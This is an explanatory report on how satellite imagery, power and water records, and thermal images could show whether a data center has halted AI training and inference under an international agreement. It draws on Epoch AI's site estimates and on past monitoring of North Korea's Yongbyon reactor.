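# Satellite and power-grid signals of whether a data center has stopped running AI workloads

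## What changes outside a data center when it stops computing

A data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies train and run most large artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centers. A data center takes in electricity through heavy cables and gives off heat through rows of fans, and people outside the fence can observe parts of both processes. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, puts typical electricity demand at tens to hundreds of megawatts (a megawatt, MW, is a million watts), with sites of 1,000 MW now emerging.

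In September 2026, worry about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the American and Chinese leaders' next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). If rival states ever agreed to stop some of their AI work, each would want evidence that the other had done so, and might need these outward signs to get it. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another.

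Suppose a government announces that all AI training and inference at a named site has stopped. Training creates or changes a model, usually with many chips working in step. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests. A partial halt stops only some of this work. The government's rival cannot send anyone inside, so it needs to know what should look different from outside.

The main changes should be that the site draws less electricity and gives off less heat. Fans slow down or stop, cooling towers evaporate less water, and less current flows through the substation. The buildings, chillers and power lines stay in place. The size of the drop depends on what the operator does with the machines afterward, and some legitimate choices would leave electricity use and heat almost unchanged.

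### From the grid to the air

Electricity usually reaches a data center on high-voltage lines that end at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues AI data centers, says in its working notes, *Methodology*, that almost every site eventually connects to the grid, even if it starts up on its own power plant. Power generated on site, for instance by gas turbines, never appears in the grid's load figures, so an observer can't see it there.

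Cables run from the substation to the data halls. More transformers and power supplies lower the voltage again and convert alternating current into the direct current that chips need. Each conversion turns a little of the electricity into heat. The rest reaches the servers, where chips compute by switching currents through billions of transistors, and electrical resistance turns that energy into heat too.

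Hardly any of the electricity a data center uses can leave in a form other than heat. An aluminium smelter ships out some of its electricity as chemical energy in the metal, but a data center sends out data as pulses of light in glass fibre, which carry almost no energy. An engineer on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network operators, guessed offhand that perhaps a millionth of one percent of a data center's energy leaves through its cables. For a site that draws 100 MW, that would be one watt. Even if the guess were a thousand times too low, the amount would be negligible.

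The heat has to leave the building or the chips will overheat. Air or a liquid carries it from the servers to equipment outdoors or on the roof. Air-cooled systems use fans to blow air across coils. Water-cooled systems typically need cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it. When the warm, moist air from a tower meets colder air, it can form a visible cloud called a cooling plume.

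Over a day or so, the heat that leaves a site almost equals the electricity that enters it. Over minutes the two can diverge, because electrical demand can collapse in a second while warm water, concrete and steel take much longer to cool. An outside observer without access to electricity records can look for the same energy as heat, and one with both electricity records and heat measurements can check them against each other. Heat alone can't show what the electricity was used for, because a megawatt of heat from AI training is physically the same as a megawatt from weather forecasting or a large electric heater.

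### IT power and facility power

Two quantities need separate names. IT power is the electricity that servers and networking equipment draw. Facility power is everything the site uses: IT power plus cooling, conversion losses and lighting. Engineers relate the two with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = facility energy ÷ IT energy, over the same period

For example, a site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 draws 120 MW. The other 20 MW runs the fans, pumps, air handling and lights, or is lost as heat in the power equipment. All 120 MW ends up as heat, including the power used for cooling.

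Published PUE values vary widely. *High-Performance Computing Data Center Power Usage Effectiveness*, a page from the US national laboratory NREL, gives an average of around 1.8 overall, 1.2 or less for efficiency-focused data centers, and 1.036 for NREL's own. Epoch AI cites an average of 1.44 for sites of at least 30 MW, and 1.09 across Google's data centers in 2025. The lower figures are the better guide for large AI sites, because a nine-figure electricity bill gives an operator a strong reason to cut waste. The spread still limits how precisely an observer can estimate IT power from a site's total draw. A site drawing 120 MW could have an IT power of about 86 MW (at a PUE of 1.4) or about 110 MW (at 1.09).

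PUE also changes. Hot weather raises it because cooling takes more work, so Epoch AI uses a separate "peak PUE", the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity, when it estimates how large a facility is. A halt would probably raise PUE too, since some pumps, lights and transformers use nearly as much electricity at low load as at high. As a hypothetical example, if IT power at the same 120 MW site fell from 100 MW to 20 MW while overhead fell only from 20 MW to 10 MW, the site would draw 30 MW at a PUE of 1.5. An observer who still divided by 1.2 would estimate IT power at 25 MW, which is 25% too high.

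### Five states behind the same walls

An observer who hears of a halt has to tell apart at least five conditions.

| State of the site | Electricity in, heat out | Is the claimed halt real? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Close to zero; lights, security and perhaps some pumps remain | Yes |
| Powered but idle | Below normal, but well above zero | Yes |
| Running a reduced AI service | Anywhere from just above idle to just below normal | No; at most a partial halt |
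| Running AI at full scale | Normal | No |
| Running other computing | Anywhere from just above idle to normal | Yes |

A site's electricity use is not a reliable guide to whether it has stopped running AI workloads, which is much of what makes the subject difficult. A site can keep a commitment to stop while running at full power if it switches its machines to fluid dynamics or drug screening. Another can break that commitment at a small fraction of normal power by leaving a few halls running AI models to answer requests.

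A data center at full load draws more electricity, gives off more heat, runs its fans harder and evaporates more water than one that is off, and these signals tend to rise and fall together. An idle site falls somewhere in between, because servers that are switched on draw power even when they do no useful work. The difference between off and idle matters because operators can put idle servers back to work almost at once, perhaps between two satellite passes, whereas a site that has cut power to its servers needs time to bring them back.

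Other things stay the same in all five states. The halls keep their shape, the chips stay in their racks, the transformers stay in the substation yard, and the high-voltage lines are normally live whether or not much current flows. Epoch AI counts cooling units and fans to estimate how much IT power a site could support. That count will be the same the day after a halt as the day before, because it measures the site's capacity rather than its use.

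Full-scale AI is hardest to distinguish from other full-scale computing, because the two can match in total electricity, heat and steam. Their loads might rise and fall differently from one second to the next, but only someone measuring close to the site could see that. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that large-scale power signatures reveal very little about the computations behind them.

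### Less power, less computing, no AI

Separate evidence is needed to show that a site uses less power, that it computes less, and that it runs no AI. People who discuss a halt often treat these three claims as the same.

A drop in a site's power use is often easy to establish, but a grid meter records only what the grid supplies. If the operator starts gas turbines on the campus, purchases from the grid fall while the facility's total power use stays the same. A cool week reduces the electricity that the fans and chillers need without affecting the servers.

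A fall in power does not prove that a site is computing less, because the operator may have installed more efficient chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that computing per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. As an illustration, a 120 MW site that replaced every chip with one two years newer could do the same work on about 47 MW at that rate, assuming that cooling and other overheads shrink in proportion. Replacing the chips in a large data center takes longer than a few days, so an observer can usually ignore this effect in the days around a claimed halt, but it would matter over a year of monitoring. An operator can also stop useful computing while keeping power steady by running a dummy load (heaters or meaningless computation).

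Power measurements are poorly suited to confirming that a site runs no AI at all. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. Suppose a site still draws 3 MW after a halt, and the operator attributes this to lights, pumps and security. If servers were in fact using all of it, it could power about 2,300 H100s. That is far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time, but plenty to serve a finished one to a select group of users. Newer chips would do more computing with the same 3 MW.

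An observer who counts every source of a site's electricity and has some idea of the chips inside can estimate the most computing the site could be doing, but not the least. The estimate is useful mainly when that maximum is very low, which makes "off" special among the five states. Chips without power cannot run anything, and all three claims hold at once. Scher and Thiergart base one of their proposals on this. An operator could unplug a data center from its main and backup supplies, and outsiders could check using the site's power draw, what they know of its on-site generation, and perhaps thermal images, which record infrared radiation that varies with surface temperature.

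That proposal stops all computing at a site, so it is unworkable for a campus that also hosts a hospital's records or a bank's payments. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise against housing AI and other computing together. They also consider unplugging only the AI servers. Outsiders might verify that from power or cooling data if the AI servers made up a large and distinctive share of the load, but the other machines would still draw power, making it less clear whether the AI work had stopped.

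### How remote sensing entered AI verification

The idea of checking a rival from a distance comes from nuclear arms control. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to inspections on Soviet soil held up agreements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how the agreements of the early 1970s avoided this problem by relying on "national technical means", which a state uses to check another without its help: satellites, aerial photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering.

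The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites. Similar language appears in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 and the New START treaty of 2010. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, borrows the wording for AI. Such a clause would matter for data centers because a roof over the cooling yard could be an innocent improvement or a way to block the view from above.

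In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) gave an early systematic account of how verification methods might apply to AI. They listed ten methods and classed five as national technical means: remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. They considered infrared images particularly promising because computing hardware gives off heat that is hard to mask. For energy monitoring, they proposed measuring the electricity that reaches a data center, converting it into an approximate number of computations, and comparing the result with what an agreement allows. They warned that coarse measurements might catch only large violations. They focused on detecting unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers, and left the detection of unauthorized inference to later work. A halt covers inference too,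 so the same methods would also have to detect it.

Two long surveys followed in July 2025, and both gave remote sensing a smaller role. Harack and colleagues distinguished unilateral verification, which needs no help from the state being checked, from cooperative verification, in which that state tries to show that it complies. They valued power data mainly for finding undeclared data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six main layers of verification, including security features in chips, sensors inside data centers and whistleblower programs, and listed satellite and infrared images as supplements. Research since then has kept its focus on cooperation. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues for tools that would let states and companies prove compliance without exposing their secrets.

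Most of this literature is about using satellites and power data to find hidden facilities. Checking a claimed halt at a named site is a narrower problem, and in one respect an easier one, because the observer already knows where to look and can compare the site's heat, steam and electricity use with its normal levels from before the announcement.

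## Optical satellite images of cooling equipment, fans and steam

A site's baseline is the record of its normal heat, steam and electricity use before a claimed halt, and the cheapest way to start one is with optical satellite images. Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so their images look like photographs taken from straight above and show little at night or through cloud. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which each pixel covers a square of ground ten metres wide.

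Optical satellite images are good for identifying a site's cooling equipment, and so for estimating how much heat it could remove. They are much less reliable for telling whether the equipment is running, although spinning fans or steam sometimes show that it is.

### Recognising a site and estimating its capacity

From above, a data center can look like a warehouse because both are large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for three features together. Cooling equipment stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators, mostly diesel, look like rows of plain boxes along the walls. The third feature is a nearby substation, which in the United States looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables. In China, the substation is often inside a building, with only the cables visible. Warehouses instead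 have trucks and loading bays around their edges.

An analyst checking a named site has to decide which equipment belongs to it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a substation next to a data hall may serve an unrelated neighbour. The federation says that identifying most of these features requires a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel or better.

The next step is to identify the type of cooling. Air-cooled chillers, which refrigerate the water that cools the servers, look like shipping containers with grids of small fans. Cooling towers have far fewer fans, each several times wider. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area predict how much heat a unit can remove. It then applies two formulas:

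IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the units remove from power supplies and lights, which makes their capacity higher than the IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at sites of the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better evidence.

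One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. Epoch AI checked this against a permit, which listed a nominal water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat for every three gallons a minute, so this flow corresponds to 211.7 MW. For illustration, an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1 would convert the model's estimate to 191 MW of IT power, and a peak PUE of 1.2 would then give 230 MW of facility power.

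The Omaha example makes the model look more accurate than it usually is. Product specifications suggest that real capacity could be as much as twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where other figures were available, such as estimates from the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of them, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same figures. More generally, Epoch AI estimates that the IT power it gives for a site will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 MW.

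Mistaking the type of cooling can cause even larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts (1,500 MW). That was so unrealistic for a building of that size that it exposed the mistake, and the units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. A similar mistake that raised the estimate for a 100 MW site to 180 MW might have gone unnoticed.

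The method does not work at all on some building designs. The standard Amazon Web Services building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large sites can be found from orbit mostly because the chillers they need are hard to hide.

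Other records can narrow the range. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six sources on power capacity, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. An analyst may have much less information about a rival state's site, where permits are often not public. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), and most of the sites in it are American. Analysts would have to build a baseline from scratch for many sites where a halt might matter.

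### Capacity, current load and tenants

A site's normal load can be far below its cooling capacity, because operators install spare units in case some fail and enough cooling for the hottest afternoon of the year. A site with 200 MW of cooling might run at 120 MW for months. The Federation of American Scientists therefore treats estimates from cooling equipment as approximations of capacity, and considers optical images better suited to tracking construction than operations.

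Its case study shows that satellite images can be used to check construction progress, which is easier than detecting a shutdown. The company Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from April 3 showed large areas of bare ground where foundations had yet to be laid, and images from later months suggested that the steel was only nearing completion around August. A completed data center shows no comparably clear change when it stops work, and a full car park shows only that staff are probably present.

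Analysts need to check a catalogue's "operational" label before using it in a baseline. Epoch AI's *Meta Gallatin* page lists Building 1 as operational because construction activity around it had ended and about six months had passed since the structure was finished. That is a sensible guess, but it doesn't establish that anyone had seen the cooling equipment running. An analyst who took the label as proof of normal operation and saw still fans after a halt could conclude that they had stopped, when they may have been still before the halt too.

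Images also give little evidence of whose work a site does. Epoch AI notes that AI companies rent computing from cloud companies, often under secret arrangements, so it may be unclear who uses a site and how much of it they use, even when the estimate of its hardware is very accurate. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. If a site has several tenants, one could stop all its AI work while the others' work kept the cooling equipment running.

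### Coloured fringes on spinning fans

A single satellite image can show movement because most satellites do not record all the colours at the same instant. The sensor has separate strips for red, green, blue and other bands of light, and as the satellite moves, each strip passes over the same spot on the ground a fraction of a second after the one before. When software lines up the bands to make a colour picture, anything that moved appears in a slightly different place in each colour. In *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images*, Keto and Watters (2024) show an aircraft on a San Diego runway that appears three times, in red, green and blue, and calculate from the spacing that it was moving at about 38 metres a second.

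The time gaps between bands vary a good deal between satellites. *Exploiting Satellite Focal Plane Geometry for Automatic Extraction of Traffic Flow* (Krauß, 2014) reports a delay of about 0.32 seconds between the yellow and red bands on the WorldView-2 satellite, while blue, green and red follow one another at intervals of only 0.008 seconds. On the French Pléiades satellites, the sharp black-and-white image and the coarser colour image are taken about 0.15 seconds apart.

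A turning fan produces coloured fringes in the image because its blades move between the exposures of the different colour bands. A large cooling-tower fan turning twice a second would rotate 108 degrees in 0.15 seconds, easily enough to spoil the match between the bands. In 0.008 seconds it would rotate less than 6 degrees, and the fringe might be too faint to see. A small chiller fan turning fifteen times a second would rotate 43 degrees in 0.008 seconds, but it is a much smaller target. The colour pixels of WorldView-2 and Pléiades are about two metres wide, so even a 5.5-metre fan spans fewer than three of them.

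Height can produce a similar effect, because the satellite views a tall object from a slightly different angle in each band. Keto and Watters note that this often makes clouds look as if they are moving. Rooftop fans are too low for it to matter much. According to the figures in Krauß, an object 300 metres up shifts by about half a metre in a Pléiades image, so one 20 metres up would shift by about three centimetres. Poor alignment of the bands is a more likely source of error, and an analyst can check for it by looking at pipes, railings and parked cars near the fans. If those objects have the same fringes, the fans may be standing still.

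Epoch AI has used fringes mainly to decide whether new buildings have started up. Its *Meta Eagle Mountain* page reports that a small number of fans at Meta's data center in Utah had fringes on September 8, 2025. Construction equipment and unfinished ground still surrounded the two buildings, and Epoch AI concluded that both were being tested. By early May 2026, many fans had fringes and cars stood at the entrances, which Epoch AI called strong evidence that the site was operational. Early May in Utah is normally cooler than early September, so weather alone should have reduced the number of running fans, which makes Epoch AI's conclusion more convincing.

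Epoch AI makes a bolder judgement from the same kind of evidence on its *CoreWeave Chester VA* page. It counted Building 2 as operational because of fringes on cooling-tower fans in May 2026, and its estimate for the Virginia site rose from 27 to 82 MW of IT power. The fringes are decent evidence that Building 2 had some heat to remove. They can't support the 82 MW figure by themselves, since a fan may look much the same whether its building is at a tenth of full load or at full load.

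Fan speed is hard to determine from the fringes partly because a fan's blades are alike. A ten-blade fan looks the same after every 36 degrees of rotation, so one that has turned 108 degrees between two exposures appears not to have moved. Different speeds can produce the same fringe, and at some speeds a spinning fan may show none between a particular pair of bands. The Federation of American Scientists lists fan speed among the things that images of cooling towers cannot reveal.

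Operators can also save electricity by running many fans slowly. A fan's power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed can move as much air as one at full speed while using about a quarter of the electricity. When the load on a site falls by half, an efficient control system may slow every fan and switch none off, so every fan would still have a fringe. The same could happen if the operator stopped all AI work but left the servers idling.

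Fans can turn even when a building is doing no useful work. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* page describes fringes, suggesting motion, on a few fans at an Alabama site that Epoch AI still counted as having 0 MW of IT power. Testing, scheduled maintenance or a control system purging warm water could each explain why a few fans were turning.

Stopped fans can also be misleading, especially in winter. Eagle Mountain uses dry coolers, which blow outside air over pipes of warm liquid without evaporating water. The heat they remove depends on the airflow and on how much colder the air is than the liquid. If the liquid is at 40°C, the difference is 10 degrees on a 30°C day and 40 degrees on a 0°C day, so removing the same heat on the colder day takes only about a quarter of the airflow. An analyst comparing a July image with a January one could therefore see that three quarters of the fans had stopped,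 even though the site's computing had not changed.

A claimed halt is best checked by comparing images from days with similar temperatures. If several such pairs showed a change from fringes on most fans to fringes on none, that would be hard to reconcile with full-scale operation at an air-cooled site, though a small AI service could still be running in one hall. The risk of error is hard to quantify from published work, because Epoch AI gives an error range for its capacity estimates but not for its readings of fans. Krauß's test with vehicles suggests some caution. His software correctly found 51% of the moving vehicles that people had marked in a WorldView-2 image of Munich, and it missed many that contrasted poorly with the road. A dark fan inside a dark housing also has little contrast, so its motion could be missed too.

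### Why cooling plumes appear and disappear

Sites with cooling towers may offer a more visible sign, the cooling plume. The air leaving a tower holds nearly as much water vapour as it can. This vapour is invisible, but as the air cools by mixing with the air outside, some of the vapour condenses into a cloud of droplets, commonly called steam.

A visible plume forms when a tower's exhaust mixes with outside air and the mixture contains more water vapour than it can hold. This can happen because the amount of vapour air can hold rises faster and faster with temperature. A cubic metre can hold about 7 grams at 5°C, 15 grams at 17.5°C and 30 grams at 30°C. If saturated air leaves a tower at 30°C and mixes with an equal amount of 5°C outside air containing about 5 grams per cubic metre, the mixture is at roughly 17.5°C. Each cubic metre then contains about 18 grams of vapour but can hold only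 about 15, so the excess condenses into droplets.

On a hot, dry day the same tower may produce no visible plume. If the outside air is at 32°C and contains 10 grams of vapour, the mixture contains about 20 grams at 31°C, a temperature at which it could hold 32. No vapour condenses, although the tower may be removing as much heat as it did in the cold. Dry coolers produce no plume in any weather because they add no water to the air.

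Steam from a data center can be unmistakable in cold weather. Columbus Free Press' *Google's Columbus Data Center Secrets Exposed* describes a plume from a Google data center in Ohio that people could see for miles on a day well below freezing. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* page calls visible steam in March 2026 clear evidence that both buildings at another Google site in the state were operational. Before then, Epoch AI had assumed that Building 1 had been operational since January 2024, based on construction progress and a company spokesperson's remark about the opening date.

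Power plants provide a larger test of how much an observer can learn from plumes. In *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024), researchers from WattTime and TransitionZero, two members of the emissions-tracking coalition Climate TRACE, trained software to judge from satellite images whether a plant was running and how much power it was generating. They could check the software's answers against the hourly output that many plants in the United States, Europe and Australia report.

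In telling whether plants with large cooling towers were on or off, the software scored between 0.93 and 0.96 on a measure of precision where 1 is perfect and always guessing "on" would score 0.5. It did about as well with Sentinel-2's ten-metre pixels as with three-metre images from the company Planet Labs. At plants that did not meet the strict criteria for training, the scores fell to between 0.74 and 0.78. Data centers would be even harder to classify, because their cooling towers are far smaller than those at the training plants, which could each generate at least 500 MW.

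Estimating a plant's output was harder. From a single image, the typical error for the same two satellite systems was 20 to 22% of the plant's full capacity, compared with 34% when assuming that every plant ran at the average rate. Using many images to estimate average output over 30 days reduced the error to roughly 15 to 20% in most tests. An observer might notice a site going from full load to nothing, but probably not a fall from 100% to 85%.

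Two details of the study matter for checking a halt. The researchers excluded some images as faulty data because they showed a plume when the plant had reported no output for at least an hour. Some of those reports may well have been wrong, but excluding the images also removed cases in which a plume outlasted the activity that produced it. The satellites also all passed over in the morning, at around 11 a.m. local time on average, so a site that ran AI only at night could look idle in every image.

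For plumes from chimneys with a particular pollution filter, the researchers also discarded images from days at 32°C or above, at 24°C or above with relative humidity of 36% or less, or at 14°C or above with humidity of 26% or less. They did not apply these limits to plumes from the plants' cooling towers, which are larger and survive in somewhat warmer conditions. For the smaller towers at data centers, an analyst would do better to work out limits from the site's own baseline.

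Missing plumes are stronger evidence of a halt if plumes were common in similar weather before the announcement. Suppose nine out of ten clear images from cold mornings before the announcement showed a plume. If three images from similar mornings afterward show none, the chance of this happening while the site runs normally is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the images instead came from warm days, when only four in ten had shown a plume, three in a row without one would happen about 22% of the time during normal operation. Both figures treat the images as independent, but days close together tend to have similar weather, so the true chances are probably higher.

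### Checking the plume against water records

Evaporation leaves a trail in water use as well, and the quantities are large. At the temperatures in a cooling tower, evaporating one kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules of heat. To remove 100 MW, or 100 million joules every second, a site has to evaporate

100,000,000 ÷ 2,400,000 ≈ 42 kilograms of water a second

That comes to about 3,600 cubic metres a day, more than an Olympic swimming pool holds. If such a site turned its machines off, nearly all of this demand would disappear.

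Google's figures for Lancaster allow a rough check. The site used 207 million gallons of water in 2024, according to the Columbus Free Press, or about 2,140 cubic metres a day. Evaporating all of it would have removed an average of about 60 MW of heat, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 68 MW for the site's IT power capacity that year. The two figures come from entirely different evidence, so the agreement is encouraging, though it may be partly coincidence.

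The estimate could be too high because towers regularly drain some water to stop minerals from building up. If a fifth of Lancaster's water were drained, evaporation would account for only 48 MW. The estimate could also be too low because some heat leaves by warming the air directly, without evaporation. This share grows in cold weather, so a site's water use can fall in winter without any reduction in computing.

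Annual water totals are also too coarse to show when a halt began. An analyst would want daily or at least weekly readings, which a water utility might have but rarely publishes. A site with its own wells may not appear in a utility's records. Where the operator can choose between evaporative and dry cooling, water use could drop to almost nothing while the servers keep running. Still, a claimed halt would look doubtful if a site that relied on cooling towers kept taking in its usual 3,600 cubic metres a day.

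### Steam at the Yongbyon reactor

For more than twenty years, analysts have used steam to judge whether a small reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, is running. The reactor produces plutonium for weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have had no access to it since April 2009, so outside observers depend heavily on satellite images.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *March 2003 Satellite Photos of Yongbyon Facilities* (2003) took a plume that had appeared over the cooling tower between February and March as the sign that the reactor had started. The Japan Times' *Mystery surrounds shutdown* compared an image from January 7, 2005, which showed vapour over the tower, with one from April 7, which showed none. South Korea believed that the reactor had shut down, but an American official said that it might have had mechanical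 trouble or that North Korea might be bluffing.

This episode closely parallels a claimed halt, because North Korea had told an outsider about the shutdown in advance. Arms Control Wonk's *Yongbyon Shut Down* (2005) recounts that senior officials had informed the American writer Selig Harrison of the plan, which would allow them to unload the reactor's fuel. The missing plume fitted their account. The plume was still absent in the Institute for Science and International Security's *June 10, 2005 satellite images of the 5 MWe Reactor* (2005), though a June image alone would have been weak evidence, given the season. The plume had returned by September 11, and the institute judged in its *September 11, 2005 satellite photos showing the 5MWe reactor at Yongbyon* (2005) that the reactor was operating again.

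North Korea demolished the tower on June 27, 2008, according to the picture agency Keystone-SDA's caption to the 2005 images. When the reactor later restarted without it, analysts had to look for steam from the generator building and for cooling water flowing into the nearby river. Both appeared from late August 2013. The IAEA called them consistent with operation but did not say that the reactor was fully operational, according to DW's *N Korea reactor may be operational* (2014).

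Analysts grew more careful about inferring a shutdown from missing signals. When images from August 27 and September 29, 2014 showed neither steam nor water, the Institute for Science and International Security said only that the reactor was possibly "partially or completely shut down" (The Korea Times, 2014).

Satellite images of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor in 2018 justified the caution. Albright and Burkhard (2018), in *Evidence that the Yongbyon 5 Megawatt-Electric Reactor Remains Operational*, found steam in an image from January 17 but none in one from January 30. They judged that the reactor was still running, partly because hot water seemed to be coming from the discharge pipe. In late February, 38 North, a website that analyses North Korea, saw steam and melted river ice but no visible discharge of water (*North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, 2018). Its analysts suspected that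 North Korea might have extended the pipe into the river, which would have hidden the discharge.

38 North's *Infrastructure Improvements at North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Research Facility* (2018) reports that by June there was no visible steam from the reactor and only a little water. The reactor might have stopped, since it would still need some cooling after shutdown, but the analysts could not rule out that the time of year and the resolution of the image explained the missing steam. An observer looking at a data center in summer would have the same doubt.

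Visible steam has been the more dependable of the two signs. None of these reports describes steam that later proved to have come from a stopped reactor, although nobody could go inside to check. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the IAEA as saying that without access it "cannot confirm" whether the facilities are operating. Steam is also a poor guide to what a plant is for. In spring 2021 a coal-fired plant at Yongbyon was supplying steam to the laboratory that can separate plutonium from used fuel, but 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2021) concluded that neither steam nor heat was enough to show that the laboratory was doing so.

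Missing steam was most clearly misleading later that year. Cooling water was flowing from the reactor on August 25, but 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2021) noted that no steam had appeared, unlike in earlier periods of operation. 38 North saw no water flowing on October 1 but saw some the next day. It did not report steam from the generator hall until November 23. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, then examined thermal infrared images from September through November. They found that the water was warm and concluded that the reactor was operating, including in weeks when 38 North's steam sightings alone would have suggested it was off.

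## Thermal images of roofs and cooling yards

Every surface gives off thermal infrared radiation, which grows stronger as the surface gets hotter. This is how analysts could tell that the water leaving the Yongbyon reactor was warm. Thermal images of a data center can show warm cooling equipment even when there is no steam and the fans are too small to make out. They can also be taken at night, but clouds block them as they do optical images.

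Thermal images are better at showing where a site gives off heat than how much. Satellites can now distinguish individual banks of chillers, but nobody seems to have published a test that compares such images with a data center's known electricity use. The closest equivalent uses images of uranium enrichment plants in the 1980s and 1990s.

### From radiation to temperature

The power that a surface radiates depends on its temperature and its material:

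Radiated power per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of a perfect radiator's output that the surface gives off at the same temperature. A perfect radiator at 27°C gives off about 460 watts per square metre, and each extra degree adds about 6 watts.

A satellite's detector picks up only part of this radiation, at wavelengths that pass easily through air. The operator calibrates the detector against surfaces of known temperature. Software then corrects for the air and the surface material and calculates the surface's temperature. An error in either correction can be larger than the signal from a data center.

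Emissivity is a major source of error in thermal images of industrial sites. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, put it between 0.85 and 1 for most non-metallic surfaces. If a roof at 27°C has an emissivity of 0.9 but the software is set to 1, the reading would be about 19°C, not counting any radiation the roof reflects from the sky. Bare metal has a much lower emissivity and can look cold whatever its temperature. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* includes a night image taken from an aircraft over the docks at Birkenhead, England, in which the dark shapes are probably metal roofs.

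An analyst can avoid much of this error by comparing images of the same roof before and after a claimed halt, since its material should be the same in both. Snow, standing water or fresh paint could still spoil the comparison. Wind cools a warm roof toward the temperature of its surroundings but doesn't affect its emissivity, so Zhang and von Hippel suggest comparing images from a still day and a windy one. If a roof looks equally "warm" in both, its material is probably the reason.

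Air absorbs some of the thermal radiation from a surface before it reaches the satellite and adds some of its own, especially when the air is humid, so true surface temperatures are hard to measure. The temperature difference between a cooling yard and the field next to it is easier to measure, because the satellite measures both through nearly the same air.

On a summer afternoon, sunlight can make a dark roof far hotter than the grass around it even when nothing is running inside, and the roof can stay warm well into the evening. The best images are taken in the hours before dawn, when roofs and paving have lost most of the day's heat. Anything still much warmer than its surroundings then is more likely to be heated from inside the site.

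### Free and commercial thermal satellites

Thermal images are much coarser than optical ones. Objects below 100°C radiate mostly at wavelengths longer than 8 micrometres, roughly twenty times those of visible light. A telescope at the same height needs an opening about twenty times as wide to form an equally sharp image at these wavelengths.

The US government's Landsat 8 and Landsat 9 satellites provide free thermal images with pixels 100 metres wide. The files use a 30-metre grid, so the images look sharper than they are. Each satellite passes over a site every 16 days, and their orbits are staggered so that one passes every eight days. If cloud spoils half the images, an analyst gets about one usable image every 16 days. Most images are from mid-morning, when the sun is already heating the roofs, and night images are much rarer.

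The British company SatVu sells images with pixels 3.5 metres wide. Its HotSat satellites record mid-wave infrared, which has shorter wavelengths than the radiation Landsat measures, so a small telescope can produce a sharper image. But sunlight also contains a good deal of mid-wave infrared, some of which reflects off roofs and makes daytime images harder to interpret.

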